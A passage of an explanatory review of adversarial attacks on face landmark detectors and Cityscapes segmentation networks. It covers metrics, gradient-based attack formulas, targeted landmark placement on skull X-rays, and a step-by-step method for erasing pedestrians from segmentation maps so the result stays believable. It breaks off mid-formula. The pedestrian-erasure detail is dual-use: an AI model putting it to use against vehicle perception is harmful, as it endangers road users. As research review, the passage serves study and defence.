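# Adversarial attacks on face landmark detectors and street-scene segmentation networks: which goals are achievable

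## What do these networks output, and what counts as a successful attack?

A face landmark detector takes a picture of a face and returns the positions of named points on it, called landmarks or keypoints, such as those at the corners of the eyes, at the tip of the nose and along the jaw. Software uses landmarks to animate faces, read expressions and check whether a driver is drowsy or distracted. A semantic segmentation network takes a picture, often of a street, and assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. Automated vehicles, robots and surveillance systems use the resulting map to tell what is in front of the camera and where.

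An adversarial attack alters the input image so that the network gives a wrong output. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label, so an attack either changes the label or fails. A landmark detector returns dozens of linked positions, and a segmentation network labels each of perhaps two million pixels. An attacker can have many different goals for these outputs and can achieve a goal only in part, so whether an attack succeeds depends on the goal and on how success is measured.

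### How a network locates landmarks

The dataset of annotated faces that a network trains on determines how many landmarks it outputs and the exact spot each one marks. *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications* (Khabarlak and Koriashkina, 2021) surveys the common datasets: AFLW marks 21 points per face, COFW 29, 300W 68 and WFLW 98. So a detector trained on 300W outputs 136 numbers, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each of 68 points.

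The simpler way to produce the coordinates is direct regression, in which the network's last layer outputs them. *Efficient Facial Landmark Detection for Embedded Systems* (2024) uses it for small devices because it is fast. In Khabarlak and Koriashkina's comparison, the fastest direct method took 1.2 milliseconds on a graphics processor and the fastest heatmap method took 4.0, but both were much less accurate than the best method.

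In heatmap regression, the network outputs a heatmap for each landmark, which is a grid of scores for how likely the landmark is to lie in each cell. A separate step, called argmax, then picks the cell with the highest score. The most accurate detectors in the survey work this way. A typical network turns a 256 × 256 image into 64 × 64 heatmaps, so picking a cell locates the landmark only to within a block of 4 × 4 pixels. *Cascaded Dual Vision Transformer for Accurate Facial Landmark Detection* (2024) lists this rounding error as a common weakness of the design.

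Argmax also gives no usable gradient, so a network can't be trained through it. Many detectors instead use soft-argmax, which converts the scores into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average position. *Heatmap Regression without Soft-Argmax for Facial Landmark Detection* (Yang and Yeh, 2025) shows how far the two results can differ. For example, a heatmap might have a single row of cells, numbered 0 to 4, with the true landmark in cell 2. If the scores have two equal peaks, at cells 0 and 4, the weighted average is 2, which is correct, while argmax incorrectly returns 0 or 4.

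How a detector produces landmark coordinates affects what an attacker has to do. With argmax, a landmark stays in place until another heatmap cell outscores the true one, and then it jumps, possibly across the face. With soft-argmax or direct regression, the landmark moves continuously, so even a faint change to the image can shift it slightly.

### How far off is a landmark?

The standard measure is the normalised mean error (NME), the average distance between true and predicted positions divided by a measure of face size:

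$$\text{NME} = \frac{100}{N\,d}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i-\hat p_i\rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the true position of landmark $i$, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted position, $N$ is the number of landmarks and $d$ is the face size. The factor of 100 turns the result into a percentage. For 300W and WFLW, $d$ is usually the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. If the corners are 100 pixels apart, an NME of 4% means an average error of 4 pixels. Good detectors have about that much error on unaltered pictures. Yang and Yeh report 2.87% on 300W and 3.99% on WFLW.

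NME figures from different papers are often not comparable. Some papers divide the error by the size of the box around the face. *Landmark Breaker* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides it by the distance between the eye corners and reports the result as a fraction, giving 0.03 where other papers would write 3%. It also had no human annotations for its test videos and used the output of one detector, HRNet, as the ground truth. HRNet's error before any attack is therefore zero.

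An average also doesn't show how the error is spread across landmarks. Suppose the eye corners are 100 pixels apart. If a detector misplaces all 68 landmarks by 4 pixels, the NME is 4%. The NME is also 4% if it places 64 landmarks perfectly and misplaces the other four, all around one eye, by 68 pixels, but then software that watches for closed eyelids can no longer track that eye.

The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK) distinguishes the two cases. It is the share of landmarks within a set distance of their true positions. With a limit of 10 pixels, the first detector scores 100% and the second scores 94% (64 of 68 landmarks). The failure rate is the share of faces whose NME reaches some threshold, commonly 10%.

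### How a network labels a street

Most of the street-scene attacks use Cityscapes, a dataset recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them in Germany. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes 5,000 images annotated finely, pixel by pixel, which took more than an hour and a half per image, and another 20,000 annotated coarsely. The fine set is split into 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The annotators used 30 classes, and the benchmark scores the 19 that are common enough. When two people annotated the same 30 images independently, they agreed on 96% of pixels, so even a perfect network could not be expected to match the annotations everywhere.

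A segmentation network computes one score per class for every pixel, and the class with the highest score becomes that pixel's label. A full Cityscapes image measures 2048 × 1024 pixels, so with 19 classes the network computes about 40 million scores and assigns about 2.1 million labels.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. It flatters a network that gets the large surfaces right, since road and buildings fill far more of a street picture than people do. The usual headline figure is therefore mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, intersection over union (IoU) is

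$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels that correctly carry the class, $FP$ the pixels that carry it wrongly, and $FN$ the pixels that should carry it and do not. The mIoU is the average over classes.

An image might have 100 pixels, of which 60 are road, 30 are car and 10 are person. An attack could make the network label every person pixel as road without changing the labels of the other pixels.

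| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60/70 = 85.7% |
| Car | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30/30 = 100% |
| Person | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0/10 = 0% |

Pixel accuracy is still 90%. The mIoU is (85.7 + 100 + 0)/3 = 61.9%.

With three classes, the missing person clearly lowers the mean IoU. Cityscapes has 19 classes, so even if every person in the test set vanished from the output, the zero for that class would lower the mean by at most 100/19, or 5.3 points, plus a little for the classes that absorbed the pixels. The benchmark also adds up pixel counts over the whole test set before computing IoU, so erasing one pedestrian from one picture has almost no effect on the score. Cordts and colleagues point out that IoU favours objects that cover a large area, and offer a second version that gives small objects more weight.

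### The basic attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a network err. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.031. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses an ε of 16 or less in most of its experiments, because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) goes up to 32, where the perturbation becomes conspicuous.

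To find a harmful perturbation within the budget, the attacker uses the same loss that is used to train the network, a number that measures how far the output is from a given answer. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attack as holding the weights fixed and searching the permitted perturbations for the one that makes the loss as large as possible.

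The gradient of the loss with respect to the image guides the search. For each pixel value, it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Kurakin and colleagues turned this into an iterative method that most of the attacks on landmarks and segmentation build on:

$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The process starts from the clean image, $x_0 = x$. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ for the correct answer $y$, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value up or down by a small amount $\alpha$. The clip operation then brings any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, back within those limits. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten for ε = 8. Later attacks use far more steps,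 and *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 per image. The procedure is usually called projected gradient descent, although here it increases the loss.

This is an untargeted attack: it pushes the output away from the right answer and accepts any wrong one. A targeted attack seeks one particular output, $y^{*}$, that the attacker has chosen. The update changes in two places:

$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t-\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y^{*}))\big)$$

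The chosen answer replaces the correct one, and the minus sign means the image is changed to reduce the loss. For a classifier, $y^{*}$ is a single label. For a landmark detector, it is a set of positions or the heatmaps that would produce them. For a segmentation network, it is an entire label map, and the loss is the average of the per-pixel losses. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) observe in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that the attacker may in principle choose any map. In practice, the attacker has no human annotation of the scene, so they edit the network's own prediction.

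Neither update guarantees success, because the loop only follows the local slope of the loss and may run out of budget before the output changes.

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, and an attack with that access is a white-box attack. In the terminology of *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), a black-box attacker lacks the weights, but may compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Some black-box attackers can also query the target and observe its outputs. *SegPAR* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the final label map, with no scores. It also uses a different kind of budget, which limits how many pixels the attacker may alter.

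Attackers face practical constraints beyond access. A car's camera might deliver 20 frames per second, and *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) casts doubt on whether an attacker could compute a new perturbation for each one. This is why there is interest in universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns meant to work on any image. These attacks all assume that the attacker can edit the image after the camera has taken it, which someone with a printed poster cannot do.

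### Why partial success is the normal case

A segmentation attack has to change thousands of labels with one perturbation. Each output pixel depends on a patch of the input, called its receptive field, and the receptive fields of neighbouring pixels overlap heavily. Metzen and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot choose the perturbation separately for each output pixel. The gradient may point towards brightening a spot for one pixel and darkening it for another. To reduce this conflict, they drop a pixel from the loss once the network gives it the desired label with more than 75% confidence, so that its gradient no longer interferes with those of the remaining pixels.

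Untargeted attacks have a similar problem. Matyasko and colleagues explain that at a pixel that is already wrong, the usual loss keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The average loss can therefore keep rising while hardly any more pixels change labels. This makes a high loss weak evidence that an attack has done much damage, which only a count of the changed pixels can establish.

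A face landmark detector has fewer outputs than a segmentation network, but an attack must still move many of them with a single change to the image. Sun and colleagues suggest that shifting a minority of the points does not affect the overall prediction. That is true for their goal, which was to spoil the alignment of a whole face, but a system that measures how far the eyelids are open depends on only a handful of points.

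Researchers therefore report degrees of success. To compare networks with different clean accuracy fairly, Arnab and colleagues divide each network's IoU on attacked images by its IoU on clean ones, so a fall from 80% to 20% gives a ratio of 25%. *SegPAR* maximises the share of pixels whose label differs from the network's own clean prediction, because mIoU is not smooth and an attacker could not optimise it directly. This share does not measure how wrong the result is, since some of the changed pixels may have been wrong before the attack and right after it.

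### Seven goals and their tests

Attackers have pursued seven main goals against these two kinds of network, and each needs its own test.

| Goal | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Scatter the landmarks | NME rises far above its clean value; the direction of the errors does not matter |
| Move chosen landmarks | The chosen points land close to the attacker's positions and the others stay put |
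| Push landmarks out of a region | A large share of the points falls outside a box that the attacker has drawn |
| Erase a class | Nearly all pixels of that class lose their label, and nearly all other pixels keep theirs |
| Add or move objects | A recognisable object appears at the chosen place, and the rest of the map stays the same |
| Replace the whole output | The predicted map or pose matches the attacker's own almost everywhere |
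| Destroy the segmentation | Pixel accuracy and mIoU fall close to zero |

The standard measures work well for the only two plainly untargeted goals, scattering the landmarks and destroying the segmentation, but they can mislead for the others. A high NME shows that the landmarks moved, but not whether they moved where the attacker wanted, so a test of placement has to measure their distance from the attacker's chosen positions. When the goal is to push landmarks out of a box, *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) counts the share that are outside it.

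An attack that erases a class should be measured by both how much of that class it removes and how well it preserves the rest of the map. Turning the entire street into "sky" removes every pedestrian, but even a crude plausibility check would reject the result. Metzen and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if the image changes only subtly and the output still looks as a person would expect. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks* gives examples in which pedestrians or cars disappear and the surrounding classes fill the gap, leaving a map that is wrong but believable. Such an attack lowers mIoU less than one that corrupts the whole map, but it may be more dangerous for an emergency braking system.

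An attack that replaces the whole output can also be inconspicuous if the camera does not move. Metzen and colleagues imagine an attack on a jewellery shop's surveillance camera that makes the segmentation keep showing an empty room during a burglary. On a moving car, a fixed segmentation would soon stop matching the road.

The number of images tested matters as much as the measure of success. One altered image proves that an outcome is possible for that image and that network. A success rate over a test set shows how often the attack works, but even a high rate doesn't show what a vehicle would do with an incorrect segmentation map, because braking and steering may also depend on other sensors and earlier frames.

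## Can an attacker move landmarks, and choose where they land?

An attacker who has a detector's weights can scatter a face's landmarks almost completely. Moving chosen landmarks to chosen places is harder, but on skull X-rays it worked about four times in five. Nobody appears to have published an equally precise measurement for faces.

### How a small change makes a landmark jump

A single row of five cells is enough to show the weakness, although real heatmaps have two dimensions. Suppose the landmark is in cell 2, and the network also gives a high score to cell 4.

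| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Argmax | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 2 | 2.62 |
| After | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 4 | 2.66 |

The attacker has moved 0.02 of score from cell 2 to cell 4. With argmax, the landmark jumps two cells, or 8 pixels if each cell covers 4 × 4 pixels. If the second peak were on the other side of the face, the same change would move the landmark there. With soft-argmax, which averages the cell positions, weighted by score, the landmark moves by 0.04 of a cell.

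On a clean image, a good detector rarely produces two such similar peaks, so the attacker first has to create the second one. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, attacked networks that locate body joints, which work much like face landmark detectors. After a targeted attack, many heatmaps had two peaks, one at the correct joint and one at the attacker's chosen position. The peaks still looked much like those on clean images, so their shape did not reliably reveal the attack.

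### Detectors that output coordinates directly

Researchers have also attacked direct regressors, which have no peaks to overtake, but the published measurements concern bodies.

Shah and colleagues compared the two designs on the same type of backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. One version output joint coordinates, following an early pose network called DeepPose, and the other output heatmaps. They scored each version by the share of joints it placed within half a head's size of their true positions. After a ten-step untargeted attack at ε = 8, the regressor kept 6.8% of its clean score and the heatmap network kept 17.3%. The heatmap network did better even though only the regressor had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the same experiments, ImageNet pretraining made the heatmap design more robust.

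Shah and colleagues suggest two reasons why heatmap networks resisted the attack better than the regressor. First, a regressor's loss is closely tied to the distance between predicted and true coordinates, so raising it moves the joints, whereas a heatmap loss can rise without moving the peak that marks the joint. Second, a heatmap can't place a joint outside the picture, while the attacked regressor produced anatomically impossible bodies. But heatmaps mostly just slowed the attack. With 100 steps at the same budget, every network in the study lost more than 95% of its clean score.

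*Adversarial Learning for Coordinate Regression through k-layer Penetrating Representation* (2024) describes untargeted and targeted attacks on coordinate regression. The attacks disturb the features in one hidden layer of the network, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the whole system, and they change only a small set of pixels. The paper tests them on two- and three-dimensional body pose.

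The nearest equivalent for faces is a training method. In *Improving Robustness of Facial Landmark Detection by Defending against Adversarial Attacks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) trained one network to produce visible disturbances that raise a landmark detector's error, and trained the detector to cope with them. After this training, the NME of MDM, a detector that refines a set of coordinates in stages, fell from 4.78% to 3.98% on ordinary 300W test images. They didn't report MDM's error under attack, so the experiment doesn't show how far an attacker could have moved the landmarks. This gap matters because designers of small devices often choose direct regression for its speed.

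### Scattering the landmarks of a face

The clearest measurements on faces come from Landmark Breaker. Sun and colleagues designed it to protect people from deepfakes, in this case videos with one person's face swapped for another's. Deepfake software uses landmarks to rotate and scale each face into a standard position. If the landmarks are wrong, the face-swapping network gets a badly aligned face and produces a poor fake. The "attacker" here is therefore someone who alters pictures of a person before a forger can use them.

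The attack compares the heatmaps from the clean image with those from the altered one. It treats each heatmap as a long list of scores and minimises the sum of their cosine similarities:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{h_i^{\top}\hat h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat h_i\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the clean heatmap for landmark $i$, $\hat h_i$ is the heatmap after the attack, and $k$ is the number of landmarks. The similarity is 1 if the two heatmaps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. For example, if the clean scores are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the attack changes them to (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), the similarity falls to 0.6 and the landmark moves to the last cell.

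Halving every score would leave the similarity at 1, as it should, because argmax would still pick the same cell. The attack has to change how the scores are distributed. The loss doesn't depend on where the new peak appears, so this attack can move landmarks but can't control where they land.

Landmark Breaker also adds momentum to the basic iterative attack:

$$m_{t+1}=\lambda m_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x_t)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x_t)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\text{clip}\big(x_t-\alpha\,\text{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

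The attacker keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients and follows its sign instead of the sign of the latest gradient. This smooths out steps that would otherwise cancel each other. The attacker also divides each gradient by its size so that a single large one doesn't dominate the total. Sun and colleagues set the decay factor λ to 0.5, so the previous gradient counts half as much as the current one, and the one before that a quarter.

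They tested the method on 600 frames from 36 videos in Celeb-DF, a deepfake dataset, using 20 steps of size 1 and ε = 15. The table gives NME as a fraction, not a percentage. The last two columns show how much of the effect remained after JPEG compression.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked | JPEG quality 75 | JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| HRNet | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
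| AVS-SAN | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

An NME of 0.87 means that landmarks are off by an average of 87% of the distance between the outer eye corners. No software could align a face with such landmarks. Because HRNet's output served as the ground truth, the other two clean figures measure disagreement with HRNet rather than true error. This makes little difference to the attacked figures, because HRNet's ordinary errors are tiny compared with these displacements.

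Compression had very different effects on the three detectors. AVS-SAN's landmarks stayed scattered at both quality settings, while HRNet largely recovered, although its NME of 0.10 at quality 50 is still at the threshold researchers commonly use to count a face as a failure. Video compression gave a similar pattern: after two rounds, the NME was 0.60 for FAN, 0.20 for HRNet and 0.89 for AVS-SAN. Someone who posts a protected picture can't be sure the protection will still work after a website compresses the image.

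A single large step barely moved the landmarks, leaving NMEs of 0.04 to 0.10. Twenty small steps without momentum scattered them as thoroughly as the full method did. Momentum helped mainly after compression. At JPEG quality 75, HRNet's error was 0.24 with momentum and 0.10 without it. Momentum also made the perturbation more visible.

The perturbations had almost no effect on detectors they were not computed for. When they matched the detector, they lowered the quality of the deepfakes. Sun and colleagues measured this with structural similarity, which scores how alike two images look, with 1 meaning identical. The fakes scored 0.67 to 0.69 when the perturbation matched the detector and 0.87 to 0.89 when it did not. The altered source images scored only 0.78 to 0.81 against the originals, so the protection also reduced their picture quality. A journal version, *LandmarkBreaker* (2024), makes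 the perturbation less visible by clipping the gradients and masking the face.

### Choosing which part of the face to disturb

*Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Landmark Perturbations* (Yang and Kikuchi, 2025) extends the same cosine loss by giving each landmark a weight between 0 and 1. Setting the weight to 1 for the mouth and 0 for everything else limits the attack to the mouth. The attacker can therefore choose which landmarks to disturb, but not where they go.

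Their method attacks the jaw, eyebrows, nose, eyes and mouth for ten steps each, then all 68 landmarks together for another ten. It attacks HRNet and FAN at once, which requires the weights of both. Where the two networks' gradients conflict at a pixel, the method removes the part of FAN's gradient that opposes HRNet's. At ε = 5, a third of Landmark Breaker's budget, the NME reached 0.426 on HRNet and 0.771 on FAN.

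The figures were 0.392 and 0.714 without the rotation through facial parts, and 0.420 and 0.763 without the correction for opposing gradients. Concentrating on a few landmarks at a time therefore helped more than reconciling the two networks' gradients. Yang and Kikuchi argue that this is because attacking all the landmarks at every step averages their gradients and weakens the effect.

### Losing the face, and small errors that matter

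A landmark detector usually works on a face that another network has already found, so an attacker can also prevent landmark detection by making that network miss the face. Khabarlak and Koriashkina describe an attack that uses stickers on the cheeks or a medical mask to fool MTCNN, a face detector.

Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, measured a similar effect on bodies. They could attack the system only by querying it, and they moved the predicted joints modestly. Part of the damage came from the stage that detects the person. With one pose network, the average number of missed detections per video rose from 4.9 to 16.3.

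Their results also show that an attack can cause later errors without scattering all the joints. Under attack, a second network that used the joints to recognise the person's action lost between 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy, compared with between 1 and 6 points under random noise with the same budget. In some videos, a slight shift of the skeleton was enough to change the recognised action. An attacker who can move landmarks to plausible places may therefore do more harm than one who scatters them, because software can easily reject implausible positions, such as eyes below the chin.

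### Moving chosen landmarks and holding the rest still

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *Miss the Point*, tested such placement on side-view skull X-rays, each with 19 anatomical landmarks. Orthodontists and surgeons measure distances and angles between these landmarks, so a misplaced point could distort a treatment plan.

For each landmark, the target network produces a heatmap, a map of horizontal offsets and a map of vertical offsets. Each pixel with a heatmap score of at least 0.6 uses its offsets to vote for a position, and the position with the most votes becomes the landmark. To move a landmark convincingly, the attacker has to forge all three maps.

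The attack, called Adaptive Targeted Iterative FGSM (ATI-FGSM), works as follows:

1. The attacker divides the landmarks into targets, which should move, and stationary landmarks, which should stay.
2. For each target, the attacker draws the heatmap and offset maps that the network would produce if the landmark were at the chosen place. For each stationary landmark, the attacker keeps the network's own maps from the clean image.
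3. The network processes the current image, and the attacker computes a separate loss $L_j$ for each landmark, measuring how far its maps are from the desired ones.
4. The attacker multiplies each loss by a weight, so that the landmarks furthest from their goals count most.
5. The attacker changes every pixel value by a small step that reduces the weighted total, keeps the result within ε of the original, and returns to step 3.

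The weight in step 4 is the landmark's loss divided by the average loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j L_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{L_j}{\text{mean}(L_1,\dots,L_K)}$$

For example, three landmarks might have losses of 6, 2 and 1. The average is 3, so their weights are 2, 0.67 and 0.33, and the weighted losses are 12, 1.33 and 0.33. The landmark with the largest loss now accounts for 88% of the total instead of 67%. The attacker recomputes the weights at every step, so the other landmarks gain weight once that landmark reaches its target. For a similar reason, Metzen and colleagues dropped pixels from their segmentation loss once the network gave those pixels the desired label.

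Yao and colleagues attacked each of 250 test images twice. Each time, they picked a random set of landmarks to move and a random destination for each, within a square covering about half of the image. With ε = 8 and 300 steps, 82.2% of the targeted landmarks ended within 4 mm of their destinations. Of the landmarks the attack was meant to leave in place, 92.8% were within 4 mm of their true position, down from about 96% before the attack.

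Without the weights, about 72% of the targeted landmarks reached their destinations. The weights help, but the ordinary targeted attack accounts for most of the success.

### Why the average error is so much larger than the typical one

The median distance between a targeted landmark and its destination was 0.42 mm, while the mean was 12.3 mm. More than half of the landmarks landed almost exactly where the attacker wanted, but a minority missed by a long way. If the 82% that succeeded were off by 1 mm on average, the other 18% must have been off by about 65 mm. The average distance at the start of the attack was 72 mm, so the failures ended up about as far from their destinations as they began, as one would expect if many of them never jumped.

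The same pattern appears as the budget grows:

| ε | Targets within 4 mm | Median target error | Mean target error | Stationary within 4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 65.1 mm | 65.0 mm | 95.1% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 34.1 mm | 43.3 mm | 94.3% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 0.5 mm | 22.7 mm | 93.1% |
| 8 | 82.2% | 0.42 mm | 12.3 mm | 92.8% |
| 16 | 87.3% | 0.42 mm | 9.0 mm | 92.9% |
| 32 | 88.2% | 0.42 mm | 7.9 mm | 92.1% |

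Between ε = 2 and ε = 4, the landmarks' median distance from their destinations falls from 34 mm to half a millimetre. The larger budget lets more landmarks reach their destinations, rather than moving all of them somewhat closer.

The median of 0.42 mm is also smaller than the detector's normal error, which was a median of 1.08 mm from the true position on stationary landmarks. The attacker could place a landmark more precisely than the network could find the real one, probably because the attacker's destination is an exact point, while even doctors find anatomical landmarks hard to locate exactly.

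Time limits the attack more than precision does. Yao and colleagues arranged all 19 landmarks on one X-ray to spell "MICCAI", the name of a medical imaging conference. Most of the points landed where intended, but the attack took 3,000 steps and ten minutes on a graphics processor. At that speed, the 300 steps of the main experiment take about a minute per image, which is fast enough for tampering with a stored X-ray but far too slow for live video.

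### Why neighbouring landmarks are hard to separate

Raising the budget from 8 to 32 increases the success rate by only 6 points, so the remaining failures must have another cause. To test whether crowding matters, Yao and colleagues compared each landmark's average distance to its five nearest neighbours with the attack's average error. The attack did worst on crowded landmarks, such as those on the chin and nose, and best on isolated ones.

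Neighbouring landmarks depend on largely the same part of the image. To send one chin point to the forehead and another to the neck, the attacker has to produce two different changes with the same pixels. Holding one point still while moving its neighbour creates the same conflict. Weighting can favour one landmark over the other, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

Many applications rely most on facial landmarks that are close together. In the 68-point scheme, six points outline each eye, and software uses the small gap between the upper and lower lids to detect whether the eye is open. To make an open eye look closed, an attacker would have to move the upper points down while keeping the lower ones in place. The X-ray result suggests that this could be difficult, but the points would only have to move a few pixels, whereas Yao and colleagues chose random destinations that were usually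 far away. Their experiment doesn't show how well an attacker could make short, coordinated moves, or shift a whole eye sideways while keeping its points together.

The result also depends on how the network was trained. Ma and Liang (2022), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, used the same kind of network and the same X-ray dataset. They found that the network became much more robust when they replaced the binary cross-entropy part of its training loss with Dice loss, which measures the overlap between the predicted and desired maps. The 82% success rate comes from one network trained in one way, so other landmark detectors could be easier or harder to control.

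### Has anyone done this to faces?

In 2019, Qiu and colleagues attacked a face landmark detector, with one task that rotated the eyes and another that pushed landmarks out of a region. Shah and colleagues steered body joints towards chosen poses the same year. Two later claims to be first are therefore too broad. In July 2020, Yao and colleagues called their method, ATI-FGSM, the first targeted attack on multiple landmark detection. Later that year, Sun and colleagues called their work on Landmark Breaker the first study of the vulnerabilities of facial landmark extractors. ATI-FGSM may well be the first targeted attack on medical landmarks, and Landmark Breaker the first attack on face landmarks meant to obstruct deepfakes.

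More recent work has not closed the gap on faces. Yang and Kikuchi's method disturbs chosen parts of a face without controlling where the landmarks go. *AdaptaFace* (2026) uses a targeted attack to help people control a device with facial gestures that the software would otherwise misread. It adds a subtle perturbation to each camera frame so that the recogniser gives the intended output. It computes the perturbation on a substitute model in only a few steps, which keeps it fast enough for live use. But choosing a gesture recogniser's output is a much looser goal than moving 68 landmarks to exact positions.

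## Can pedestrians be erased while the rest of the scene stays the same?

An attacker with a segmentation network's weights can make it relabel most of the pedestrian pixels in a street picture while most other pixels keep their labels. A perturbation computed for a single image does this with little change to the background labels. A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for all images, hides about as many pedestrian pixels but changes many more background labels. The best measurements are of pixels rather than people and come from an early network, so they are weak evidence about a modern car.

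### Why a believable map is worse than a ruined one

Many attacks damage a segmentation so badly that anyone can see something is wrong, as Chen, Wang and Crandall point out in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2021).

A segmentation map with only the pedestrians removed looks ordinary, because many street scenes have none. Metzen and colleagues report that 1,700 of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images contain pedestrians, so 43% do not. If the road, cars and buildings stay where they were, nothing in the labels shows that a person is missing.

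The deception can also continue across frames. The attacker makes each false map by editing the network's prediction for that frame, so the false maps change over time much as the true ones would. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* gives this as the reason the method suits a moving vehicle. If the attack starts before a pedestrian comes into view, a check that compares successive frames has no sudden disappearance to detect.

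### Building the target map

The attacker first needs a map of what the network should output. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, built it with a rule that several later attacks reuse:

1. Run the network on the clean image and keep its label map.
2. Find every pixel that the network labelled as person.
3. Give each of those pixels the class of the nearest pixel that isn't a person, measured in a straight line.
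4. Leave all other labels as they are.

In the small map below, a pedestrian two pixels wide stands between a sidewalk and a parked car. The arrows show the changes.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | building | building | building | building | building | building |
| Row 2 | building | building | person → building | person → building | building | building |
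| Row 3 | building | building | person → building | person → car | car | car |
| Row 4 | sidewalk | sidewalk | person → sidewalk | person → car | car | car |

For example, the person pixel in row 3, column 3 is one step from a building pixel and two steps from a car pixel, so it becomes building. The pedestrian disappears and the car grows by one column. The new map looks like an ordinary street, though it doesn't show what was behind the pedestrian.

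Chen and colleagues use a different shortcut, giving each person pixel the class that the network originally ranked second for it. This often produces a similar result.

Both rules edit the network's own prediction, so if the network already misses a pedestrian, the attacker has nothing to hide.

### A separate perturbation for each image

Fischer and colleagues then used the targeted iterative attack to push the network's output towards this map. They computed a separate perturbation for each Cityscapes validation image, at half the original width and height. The network was FCN-8s, an early segmentation design built on an image classifier.

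At ε of about 10, the attack changed the class of over 85% of the pixels that the network had originally labelled as person. Over 97% of all other pixels, including those of cars and road, kept their original class.

Another version of the attack added noise only to the pedestrians. It computed the perturbation for the whole image as before, then removed it everywhere except on the person pixels. Most of those pixels still lost their label, and the background stayed intact even when the noise budget ε was small. At small ε, this version hid fewer person pixels than the full perturbation, but the share it hid rose as ε grew.

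Much of the attack's effect therefore comes from the noise on the pedestrians, although the noise around them helps. Fischer and colleagues didn't recompute the perturbation for the smaller area, so an attacker who did might get better results.

Speed is the main weakness of this approach. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks* reports that ICNet, a network designed for live video, processed 19 to 26 full-size frames per second on the researchers' graphics cards. One pass through the network therefore took about 40 to 50 milliseconds, nearly all of the 50 milliseconds between frames from a 20-frame-per-second camera. Fischer and colleagues' formula gives 12 steps at ε = 10, and each step needs a forward pass and a gradient computation.

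### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it in advance and adds it to each frame. Earlier researchers had found such patterns for image classifiers, but their method couldn't control which wrong label came out. Metzen and colleagues found patterns that push a segmentation network towards a kind of map the attacker chooses.

They built a target map for each of the 1,700 training images with pedestrians and looked for a single perturbation $\Xi$ that worked on all of them:

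$$\Xi_{n+1}=\text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\Xi_n-\alpha\,\text{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x L_\omega(x_k+\Xi_n,\;y_k^{*})\Big)\Big)$$

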